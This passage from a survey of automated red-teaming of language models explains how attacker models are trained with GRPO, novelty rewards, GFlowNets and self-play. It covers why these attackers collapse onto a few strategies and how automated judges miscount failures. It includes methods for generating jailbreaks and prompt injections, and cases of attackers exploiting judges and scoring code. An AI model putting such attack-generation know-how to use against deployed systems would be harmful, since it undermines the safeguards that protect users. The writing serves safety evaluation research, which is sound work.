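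Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an attack success rate usually counts requests on which at least one try succeeded, so it rises with the number of tries. They examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 tries at each request and another scored 31% with one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

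Even with the same judge and the same number of tries, a comparison can mislead. If a target's true failure rate is α, and the judge catches a share c of failures and wrongly flags a share f of other responses, then on average

reported rate = c × α + f × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that both fail half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge flags 90% of real failures and 30% of acceptable outputs on the first target, but 76% and 16% on the second. The reported failure rates are therefore 60% and 46%, and the second target looks safer only because the judge scores its outputs differently. They recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each target and each attack, which few studies do.

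### Criteria that change with reading

People's idea of failure can change as they see new outputs, although all of the above assumes that it stays fixed. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's attempts to pick out names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers call this change *criteria drift*.

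Some drift happens because people learn what they want from the outputs, but some may happen because they lower their standards to match what the model does. Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. In a red-teaming exercise, the same habit would lead people to accept a failure because it is common. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports drift and raises the question of whether people were refining their standards or reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. This is harder to determine during a search, because the attacker chooses which outputs people see.

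Software can also revise the criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds criteria to a rubric during training as new errors appear, including some that guard against gaming the score. Success rates from before and after a revision are comparable only if testers rescore the earlier responses.

### Can models replace the labellers?

Casper and colleagues had trouble with ChatGPT's labels in 2023, but several recent studies support using newer models as labellers. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two model judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another on 80 examples. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether AI agents had acted unsafely in simulated offices. The model matched the majority of three reviewers on 90.0% of 300 attempts, while pairs of reviewers agreed on 93.3%. However,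 the reviewers saw the model's verdicts alongside the attempts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from specialised material. In *FUSE* (2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety scored responses without seeing the judge's scores. The judge ranked the responses in a similar order but scored them 18 to 24 points higher on average. The experts also agreed with each other more than with the judge on whether a model had defended itself adequately (kappa of 0.71 versus 0.52). *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) found that models couldn't reliably replace people in sorting comments about security, even when the people agreed with each other. In *BabelSafe* (2026), which covers several languages, individual people matched model-written labels 81.6% of the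 time overall, but only 72.6% on responses.

When a model and a human annotator disagree, the human may be the one who is wrong. *AltRA-Test* (2026) sensibly proposes that a model may replace a human annotator if agreement across all the annotations stays statistically no worse than it was among people. But passing this test on ordinary responses wouldn't show that the model stays reliable when a search is looking for its errors.

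There is a strong case for using current models for routine scoring, since no team of people could keep up with an automated attacker. The case for letting models decide the final count is much weaker, because in the base-rate example people would have to read only 288 responses to remove all 198 false alarms.

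## Why a search rewarded for success narrows

Even with a perfect judge, an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever has worked. This narrowing, called mode collapse, affected the early attackers built by Perez and colleagues and by Casper and colleagues, and today's much more capable attackers still narrow during training.

### One group of 16 attacks

Researchers now train many attackers with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares attacks with one another. The attacker writes a group of attacks that all pursue the same harmful request, and the judge gives each one a reward. The algorithm then calculates each attack's advantage:

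advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes the attack's tokens (words and word fragments) more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks and four succeed, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success therefore has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure about −0.58. If the four successful attacks share an opening that none of the others use, all four raise that opening's probability in the update, and no failure lowers it. The attacker will then use the opening more often, whether or not it contributed to the successes.

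Because GRPO compares each attack with the group's average, it can also suppress attacks that work. In this group, where the average attack succeeds 25% of the time, an approach that succeeds 20% of the time has an expected advantage of 0.2 × 1.73 − 0.8 × 0.58, or about −0.12. Training will make that approach rarer, even if it is the only one that reaches a particular failure mode.

If all 16 attacks succeed, or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The rewards don't show which failed attack came closest to succeeding, and 16 different successful attacks get the same reward as 16 near-copies.

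### Why common attacks become more common

An attack can also gain from being common. Suppose that six of the 16 attacks use opening A and two of them succeed, while three use opening B and one of them succeeds. The other seven attacks produce the fourth success. Both openings succeed one time in three, but the advantages of the six A attacks add up to about 1.15, and those of the three B attacks to about 0.58. The update therefore pushes A up about twice as much as B, and A, which was already twice as common, increases its lead.

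Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a general version of this effect. For any two outcomes A and B, in an idealised model of training,

rate of change of log(p_A / p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B.

Here p is the probability that the model produces the outcome, and a is how far the outcome's reward exceeds the model's average reward. If A and B have the same above-average reward, the right-hand side is positive whenever A is more common. The paper argues that a KL penalty only opposes this pull and needs careful tuning, which fits the results of Perez and colleagues.

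The paper also calls collapse inevitable and describes the ratio between outcomes as growing exponentially. This seems too strong for equally good attacks. As failing attacks become rarer, the average reward rises towards that of the successful attacks, so the successful attacks' advantages shrink and the drift slows. The drift doesn't slow in this way for an attacker that still fails fairly often.

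As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. They tried this on an artificial grid with four equally good regions. Ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. They also tested it on reasoning problems and molecule design.

Red-teamers would find the correction harder to apply, because they would first have to decide which attacks count as the same outcome. If they compared exact wording, nearly every attack in a group of 16 would be unique. Every reward would then be multiplied by 16, and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the multiplication.

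### Varied wording, same approach

Researchers at Microsoft also tried two remedies, and both failed because new wording is not necessarily a new approach. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, which trains attackers with GRPO and can train the target alongside them. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the target, a 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate on requests held out from training rose from 23.3% to 79.1% with a single prompt, and from 59.1% to 90.0% in a short conversation. But as training went on, the attacker came to present almost every request in the same kind of setting.

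The researchers tried to restore variety by raising the attacker's token entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its next token is. One remedy added a bonus for entropy in the first five tokens, which usually determine the attack's approach. The other rescaled the parts of each update that raise and lower entropy so that they balanced. They trained three attackers, identical except for the remedy, for 200 steps and had each write eight attacks per test request.

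| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Balanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered their success rate by about ten percentage points. The researchers read samples and found that the settings differed more on the surface, but the underlying approach was nearly always the same. Raising the maximum weight of the bonus from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker's output incoherent. Balancing the updates avoided that problem but left the attacks about as uniform as before.

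Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the collapse is in the attacker's strategies. The reward favours whatever works reliably, and an attacker can raise its entropy by rephrasing, without changing strategy. Their evidence is a reading of samples from one attacker model, but *PIPETTE* (2026) reports something similar for other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Those attackers could satisfy terms meant to encourage diversity by rewording a few strategies, and their estimated coverage of unseen attacks stopped growing during training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly, and *CoFiBreak* (2026) does so by favouring strategies that the rest of the group neglects.

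Narrow attacks may also have left gaps in the targets trained against them. One target trained alongside an AdvGRPO attacker failed on 4.7% of a standard set of harmful requests, the same rate as a target trained with another method, AdvGame. On jailbreaks in a different style, it failed 24.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the AdvGame target. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker's narrow range may be the reason, but the comparison can't confirm this because the two methods also differ in other ways.

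### How much variety an attacker loses

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tried to reproduce and measure the collapse. The attacker was again a 14-billion-parameter model, and the target was Phi-4-mini, Microsoft's small model. Each training round updated the attacker twice with GRPO, rewarding only success, and then updated the target once to refuse attacks that had worked. For each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. Three runs of 24 attacker updates produced 110,592 attacks in total.

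To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests after every update, and converted them to embeddings. The measure, *attack diversity retention*, compares attacks only with others on the same request:

retention = average distance between attacks on the same request, after training / the same average before training

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were at the start, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of their spread. In the second run, for example, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, a retention of 0.60.

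In final checks on freshly written attacks, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. The share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt succeeded against the original target rose from 4% to 85% in the first run, from 0% to 58% in the second and from 0% to 77% in the third. At the last regular measurement, for every request in all three runs, at least one of the eight attacks worked, so success rates alone would not have revealed a problem.

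Before the decline began, retention rose to 1.41 after the first update in one run and to 1.66 after the second in another, so someone checking early could have concluded that training was making the attacks more varied. The attacker learned only from groups that contained both successes and failures, and the share of such groups rose from 39% early on to 89% by the end.

Some of the measured decline comes from the length of the attacks. Longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before training, and in two of the runs the attacks roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was between 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also chose to stop after seeing that all three runs had fallen clearly below 0.75, though the budget was one consideration. Stopping at that point may make the final figures look more certain than they are.

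Retention doesn't measure how many strategies the attacks use. Tava's software sorted successful attacks into seven families, and across the three runs the share belonging to one family rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. But in the third run, the last update's successes were spread over four families, with the largest at only 32%, and retention was still 0.63. Attacks within a family can become more alike while the mix of families stays fairly even. A tester therefore needs to measure both retention and the mix of families, and should preferably have a person check the software's labels, which nobody did in this study.

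### Six possible causes

The first study couldn't explain the narrowing, because it trained every attacker in the same way. In a follow-up, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, considered six causes:

- The target learns to refuse most attacks, so that few kinds still work.
- Some attacks succeed more often than others for reasons unrelated to training.
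- The reward amplifies any such difference.
- Each update uses at most 512 of the 1,536 attacks, and the selection may be skewed.
- A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow range.
- The measure of diversity itself is misleading.

Tava trained three new attackers for 24 iterations. One faced a target that kept learning, as before, and another faced a frozen target. The third faced a learning target but had half the usual learning rate.

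| | Learning target | Frozen target | Learning target, slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 iterations | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 iterations | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks after 12 iterations | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 iterations | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen target than against one that was being trained, which suggests that the target's learning was not the main cause. Training the target seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six iterations, but by iteration 24 the two attackers were almost equally narrow. The attacker facing the trained target had also learned much less by iteration 12.

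The gap between 0.891 and 0.496 probably overstates the delay, because each version ran only once. Tava's three earlier runs also had a learning target, and their retention at the same point was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. The average of all four is about 0.76, still well above 0.496 but much closer to it. The first two attackers in the table had identical set-ups until the target's first update, after iteration 2, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 by then.

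The evidence on the other causes is more consistent. In all three versions, attacks that most resembled an earlier success on the same request succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks. This held even when the target was frozen, so some kinds of attack have a lasting advantage. Successful attacks were also less varied than the full set of attacks in all 72 updates of the earlier runs. An algorithm that makes successful attacks more likely will therefore tend to reduce variety.

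A small advantage was enough for one pattern to dominate. Late in the run in which the target was also learning, 83% to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time. The attacker had almost abandoned the alternatives, even though they still succeeded 52% of the time. One would expect this narrowing from GRPO's arithmetic.

Tava ruled out the selection of 512 attacks as the cause of the lost variety, because those attacks had nearly the same make-up as the full set. Large updates aren't the main cause either, since the slower attacker had only small updates and still lost about 30% of its variety. Length accounted for part of the decline.

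The remaining explanation is that some attacks have a lasting advantage, which the reward amplifies. Tava calls this an association because the study never changed the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped. The source of the advantage is also unknown. One judge gave all the verdicts and nobody checked them by hand, so some of the favoured attacks could be ones the judge wrongly counts as successes. The study also measured distances with a single embedding model, which may miss differences a person would notice.

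### Making old attacks stop working

Tava updated the target by only about 12 small steps at a time. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) went further and retrained the target until known attacks stopped earning a reward, then started again with a fresh attacker.

Their attacker first searches for prompts that make the target respond harmfully, as scored by a safety classifier. The researchers then train the target to refuse the successful prompts. They also reset the attacker to its original weights and delete its record of past attempts, so that it doesn't keep returning to attacks it has already found. The next search runs against the retrained target, which no longer has the easiest failures. The researchers keep the successful prompts from every round and finally train one attacker on all of them.

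They added this procedure to a GFlowNet, a method designed to produce prompts in proportion to their rewards instead of concentrating on the best. The GFlowNet alone still tended to collapse, and many of its prompts were variations on a few kinds of harm even though their embeddings were fairly distant. Yun and colleagues therefore also measured variety by sorting prompts into a safety classifier's harm categories and checking how often two prompts fell into different ones. By that measure, retraining the target made the attacks more varied, but the gains levelled off after about five rounds.

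In the main comparison, the researchers trained one copy of a target to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts and another to refuse those from Active Attacks, then tested each copy on the other method's prompts. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on the GFlowNet's prompts, while the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded only 0.07% of the time against the other copy. Active Attacks had evidently covered nearly everything the GFlowNet found, and much that it missed. The extra training added 78 minutes to more than 22 hours, an increase of about 6%.

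The 31.28% is impressive by itself, but the paper also divides it by 0.07% to report a gain of more than 400 times. That ratio means little, because the two percentages come from different attackers against different targets, and the smaller one is so close to zero that a few prompts could double or halve the ratio.

Retraining the target also changes what the search is testing. By the fifth round, the search is attacking a modified copy of the model, so testers must try any successful prompt on the original before reporting a failure. The copy may also learn to refuse requests that resemble the old attacks but would have exposed a different failure mode. Every later round would then miss that mode. Yun and colleagues found that the retrained model did about as well as the original on six tests of general ability, but such tests don't measure this kind of over-refusal.

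The categories can show that an attacker has moved from one listed kind of harm to another, but not that it has found a kind that isn't listed.

### Training against many targets

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, uses the same idea on a far larger scale and adds a second source of variety, a population of different targets. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) trained it mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider slips into a model's input to make it disobey its developer or user. They started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI had used for the same stage of training its recent GPT-5 models.

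The method is self-play, in which the attacker and its targets train against each other and learn from the result of each round. A round starts with a scenario, such as an AI agent working with files or email. The scenario specifies the target, the attacker's goal and what the attacker may change. The attacker can test drafts on the target before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the scenario's rules, and rejected attacks earn no reward. If the attack is valid, the attacker is rewarded for achieving its goal, and the target is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its own task.

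Self-play alone didn't keep the attacks varied. In preliminary runs with a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, even though the target was learning too. This agrees with Tava's finding that a learning target only delays the narrowing. Attackers trained against a fixed target were more likely to collapse and did worse against models they hadn't trained on.

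Wallace and colleagues report that using many targets helped, especially when the targets were robust to different attacks, because no single attack then worked on all of them. To show this, they trained an attacker against nine frozen models and tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, so the attacker had adapted to individual targets. Since the nine models weren't learning, the variety in this test came from differences between them.

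But this is limited evidence of variety, because an attacker could settle on one attack for each target and still pass the test. A tester who cares about a single model would then see only one of the nine. The researchers describe "strong diversity across different attack attempts", even within one scenario, but they base this on their own reading and give no measurement comparable to Tava's. They also found that attackers often exploited ambiguities in how the scoring code defined a violation, so some of the variety may be in ways of satisfying the code.

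OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from an earlier prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human testers. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in training. Part of the gap comes from letting the attacker practise on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers without this practice and much better with it, though still not as well as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

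An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attacks, new to OpenAI at the time, that succeeded up to 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1. The same class succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6, which had been trained on attacks from GPT-Red. But each scenario supplies GPT-Red's goal, such as leaking private data or running untrusted code, so it explores methods of attack much more than kinds of harm. An attack that missed its goal but exposed some other serious weakness would earn no reward, and GPT-Red would learn to stop producing it.

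## Rewarding novelty and sampling varied attacks

Tava looked for the cause of narrowing. Other groups had already tried to prevent it, some by rewarding the attacker for novelty and others by training it to sample many successful attacks instead of only the best. Most of the models in their early experiments are now obsolete, but researchers still build on the methods and use them as baselines.

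### A reward that depends on earlier prompts

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, by Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, borrows an idea from earlier work on reinforcement learning, in which a program earns a bonus for reaching situations it hasn't met before. For an attacker's prompt x and the target's response y, training tries to raise the average of

R(y) − β × KL − λ₁ × log π(x) − λ₂ × SelfBLEU(x) − λ₃ × similarity(x).

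- R(y) is the failure score, the judge's estimate of the probability that the response is toxic.
- KL is the penalty for leaving natural language, the same one that Perez and colleagues used.
- −log π(x) is the entropy bonus. Here π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, so the bonus is larger for prompts it rarely writes.
- SelfBLEU(x) measures overlap in wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a sentence's short word sequences also appear in a set of reference sentences. SelfBLEU uses the attacker's own earlier prompts as the references, so an exact copy scores 1.
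- Similarity(x) is the average similarity between the embedding of x and those of all earlier prompts. It can catch an old idea in new words.

The researchers set β to 0.001, λ₁ to 0.01, and λ₂ and λ₃ to 1. With these weights, the failure score and the two novelty terms matter most. A made-up example, which ignores the two small terms, shows how they interact:

| | Failure score | Word overlap | Similarity | Total |
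|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of an earlier prompt | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| New prompt, slightly weaker | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| New prompt that never works | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

The slightly weaker prompt's total score is 0.80 higher than the copy's, although its failure score is 0.15 lower. If the attacker then repeats this prompt, its word overlap rises to 1 and its total falls to −0.40, so the attacker has an incentive to try a different prompt.

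The last row shows the danger of rewarding novelty, because a new prompt that never works also scores higher than a repeated prompt that does. An attacker that finds no successful prompts can therefore keep earning reward by writing new but harmless ones. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that testers must tune the weights on the novelty terms to stop them from dominating, and that the right weights may depend on the model.

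### Why randomness isn't enough

Suppose an attacker has found ten successful prompts and samples evenly from them. Its choices are as random as ten prompts allow, but its thousandth attack will still be one of the same ten. The entropy bonus depends only on the attacker's current probabilities, so it is the same whether the ten prompts are old or new. The novelty terms compare each prompt with those the attacker has already tried.

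The experiments support this argument. Adding only the entropy bonus made the prompts slightly more varied in meaning but no more varied in wording. The researchers also tried raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Even at a temperature of 2.0, an attacker without novelty rewards produced less varied prompts than the curiosity-driven attacker did at 0.7. A stronger KL penalty increased variety but made the attacks less effective, because it kept the attacker close to a model that wasn't good at red-teaming.

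### What the curiosity-driven attacker found

The attacker was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. In one experiment, it added a few words to the opening of a film review, and a GPT-2 model trained on such reviews continued the text. In another, it wrote instructions for two models trained to follow them, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B. The researchers compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, a version of the 2023 diversity bonus, and an untrained attacker with or without example attacks in its instructions. They ran each method three times.

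On film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker drew toxic text about as often as the other trained attackers, but its prompts were much more varied. On instructions, it also drew toxic responses more often than they did. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helped more on instructions because successful prompts were harder to find.

The prompts were less varied than the scores suggest. Five of nine examples the paper gives for Dolly are about sex. Many are also unfinished sentences, which Dolly tended to continue instead of treating as instructions. That is a real weakness, but a single weakness can account for many differently worded prompts.

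Hong and colleagues misdescribe the 2023 bonus in their comparison. They say it rewards varied responses from the target, and they blame its weak results on this, since old prompts can also draw varied responses. Their examples fit that description, with nearly identical prompts and varied answers. But Casper and colleagues wrote that they measured distances between "the target LM's embeddings of the generated prompts", which means the target computed the embeddings but the texts were the attacker's prompts. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also describes the bonus as acting on responses. If Hong and colleagues implemented the bonus as they describe it, their experiments don't show how the original would have done.

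Hong and colleagues also attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained to avoid toxic output, and reported 196 prompts that drew toxic responses. This is the paper's most striking result, but also its least convincing, because the printed examples look harmless. In one, the model politely replies that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gives the reply a 94% probability of being toxic. The others are similar. In a pilot study, 16 people made 100 attempts and never pushed the classifier's score above 50%, which the researchers take as evidence that automated search is powerful. But people trying to provoke real toxicity would have little reason to write the muddled questions that set off this classifier.

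### When the history grows

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, found a flaw in the similarity term. As the history grows, each new prompt changes the average less. Suppose a prompt has an average similarity of 0.20 to 10,000 earlier prompts, and the attacker then writes 100 close paraphrases of it, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the original. The original's average similarity rises only to about 0.21. An attacker that finds an unusual kind of prompt can therefore keep paraphrasing it and collect nearly the full novelty reward. SelfBLEU penalises copied wording but is less effective against paraphrases.

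DiveR-CT instead compares each prompt with the 16 most similar earlier ones. After 16 of those paraphrases, the original prompt's average similarity is 0.9, so its novelty reward has almost disappeared.

The method also aims for a target average failure score, such as 0.7, instead of maximising the score. The researchers argue that a score of 0.96 isn't meaningfully better than one of 0.83, since the judge is imperfect and both responses are probably failures. The training algorithm raises the weight on failures when the average is below the target, and lowers it to let the attacker concentrate on novelty when the average is above. The average swung back and forth across the target, which the researchers think helped the attacker abandon old topics.

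To compare the methods fairly, the researchers adjusted the curiosity-driven attacker until its success rate was close to DiveR-CT's. The target was a GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions. The Vendi score in the last column estimates how many effectively different prompts a set contains, on the paper's own scale.

| Method | Success rate | Variety in wording | Average distance between embeddings | Vendi score |
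|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, target 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, less weight on failures | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, target 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |

DiveR-CT leads on every measure of variety at both success rates, though only slightly on average distance. Most of the improvement seems to come from the target for the failure score. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version that kept the target but compared prompts with the whole history instead of their nearest neighbours. At a success rate of 69.2%, this version had a Vendi score of 0.117, compared with 0.084 for curiosity and 0.123 for the full method. The difference between this version and the full method is smaller than the variation between runs. The nearest-neighbour comparison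 helped more when the researchers added it to the curiosity-driven attacker, raising the Vendi score from 0.083 to 0.102.

Giving up the highest scores also made the attacker less likely to exploit the judge. When a second classifier rescored the attacks, the success rate fell much further for ordinary reinforcement learning than for DiveR-CT. But some false alarms remained. The published successes against Llama-2 include a sarcastic reply about zombies that the judge scored as 99% toxic.

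DiveR-CT began to produce requests related to hacking when its judge was changed from a toxicity classifier to Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that covers more kinds of harm. The target stayed the same, so the change of judge affected what the search could find. A novelty reward can spread attacks across the kinds of failure that a judge recognises, but it doesn't reward the attacker for finding any other kind.

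### Varied goals and varied styles

Two attacks can differ in what they ask for or in how they ask for it. An attacker that always requests a satirical article, each time about a different crime, varies its goals but not its style. If it asks for help with the same crime through a story, a quiz and a fake legal document, only the style varies. The average distance between the attacks' embeddings combines both kinds of variation into one number.

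In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), all at OpenAI, treated diversity and effectiveness separately. They first had a language model produce thousands of goals, either by extending a few examples or by rewriting requests from an existing dataset of human attacks. Each goal came with a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether the response explains in detail how to embezzle money. During training, a language model applied the criterion to each response, and its probability of answering "yes" became the reward. The researchers call this a rule-based reward. It lets them score each goal by its own criterion without training thousands of classifiers.

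They then trained an attacker to make five attempts at each goal in succession, with its earlier attempts in view. The reward for each attempt was a product:

reward = success × similarity to an example attack × difference in style from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt, where it keeps the attacker near the goal, and the style term applies only to later ones. Multiplying the terms discourages the attacker from neglecting any of them. An attempt with 0.9 for success and 0.1 for style has a product of 0.09 for those two terms, while one with 0.6 for both has 0.36, so the second gets a higher reward if the other terms are equal. The reward includes a brevity term because an attacker can make prompts look different by padding them with irrelevant text.

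To measure style, the researchers embedded all the goals in a batch and found the directions in which those embeddings vary. They then removed the part of each attack's embedding that lay along these directions. The remainder should reflect the manner of the attack more than its subject. The style term is 1 minus the highest similarity between the new attack's remainder and that of any earlier attack with the same goal.

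The target was GPT-4 Turbo. In the main comparison, each attacker made ten attempts at each of 654 new goals, and OpenAI's moderation service judged success.

| Method | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
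| Varied goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate is 17 percentage points lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but its attacks are much more varied. It also beats the curiosity-driven method on all three measures, although that method's success rate varied so widely between runs (a spread of 42 points either way) that the difference in success means little. Beutel and colleagues add that the curiosity-driven attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their scores.

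The results look worse later in the paper, where responses met the criterion for the attacker's assigned goal 15% of the time for the attacker trained on single attempts and only 3% of the time for those trained on several. The attackers had mostly ignored their goals and produced whatever set off the moderation service. They could do this because "success" in this experiment was the average of the moderation score and the goal score, so an attack that ignored its goal could still earn half of the available credit. Multiplying the two scores would have prevented this, but it might have left the attacker with almost no reward early on.

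The method worked more as intended when Beutel and colleagues tried it on prompt injections. No general classifier could judge these attacks, because following an instruction may be right for one user and wrong for another, so they measured success only by the goal's own criterion. The full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, and its attacks were nearly as varied overall (0.20 against 0.23).

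Even when the attacker pursues its goals, the list of goals limits which kinds of harm the search can find. A language model can easily generate 200 varied goals, but it will propose failures that people have more or less described already. The reward for style then helps the attacker find new ways to cause those failures.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

The GFlowNet (generative flow network) that Active Attacks built on is trained to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so it needs no separate novelty bonus. If only two prompts exist, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, an ideal reward-maximiser always produces the first, while an ideal GFlowNet produces the first 60% of the time and the second 40%.

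Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, applied this to language models. Their reward for a prompt x is

R(x) = (failure score)^(1/β) × (probability of x under the original model)^(1/γ).

The second factor keeps the prompts natural. For each prompt, training reduces

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²,

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x and Z is an estimate, learned during training, of the total reward of all possible prompts. The expression is zero when p(x) = R(x)/Z, which is exactly the proportional sampling that the method aims for.

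The results depend heavily on β and γ. If β is 1, failure scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give the 60:40 split above. If β is 0.1, the ratio becomes (0.9/0.6)^10, or about 58 to 1, which removes most of the variety. The naturalness factor can also reduce variety by favoring short prompts. The paper lists three grammatical prompts that all drew responses with near-certain toxicity scores, but the original model gave the shortest a log probability of −26 and the others −83 and −88. Unless γ is large, the attacker will hardly ever write the longer two.

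Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected every sufficiently toxic and natural prompt from the first stage and trained the original model to imitate them, weighting each prompt equally. The second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 hours for the first. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, the attacker's success rate was 12% after the first stage and 85% after the second.

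The attacker with a novelty reward found working prompts for three of the five targets, but none for Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat. Against Llama-2, its prompts were more varied than those of the two-stage GFlowNet, with an average distance of 0.85 compared with 0.68, but the GFlowNet succeeded 63% of the time. Varied prompts that never work are the danger shown in the last row of the worked example. The failure against Llama-2 is further reason to doubt the 196 successes that Hong and colleagues reported against that model. Lee and colleagues used a different judge, Llama Guard, and different settings, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but false alarms among the 196 would explain the gap.

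Variety also helped the attacks work on other models. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced nearly identical prompts that worked 98% of the time against Gemma-2b-it but never worked on nine of ten other models. Prompts from the two-stage GFlowNet worked on all ten, between 23% and 77% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues object that a GFlowNet has a "chicken and egg" problem. Training can correct the attacker's probabilities only for prompts the attacker has already generated, so if it never writes a certain kind of prompt, it can't learn that such prompts would earn high rewards. Lee and colleagues vary the sampling temperature and replay stored prompts, which spreads the search but doesn't direct it towards kinds of prompt it hasn't tried. Zhao and colleagues add that the method needs 3,003 known toxic prompts to start, which makes it a poor fit for a search from scratch.

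The objection is sound in principle, because a GFlowNet is guaranteed to cover every region only once it is perfectly trained, and the guarantee doesn't cover how the attacker reaches that point. But attackers trained with a novelty reward did search for unseen regions, and they found nothing there that worked against Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat. Active Attacks instead retrained the target so that attacks from familiar regions stopped earning reward.

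### What later comparisons found

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, traced much of the GFlowNet's own narrowing to Z. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, and a bad estimate pushes the attacker towards a few high-reward ones. Their method compares prompts in pairs and reduces

[log(p(x₁)/p(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]².

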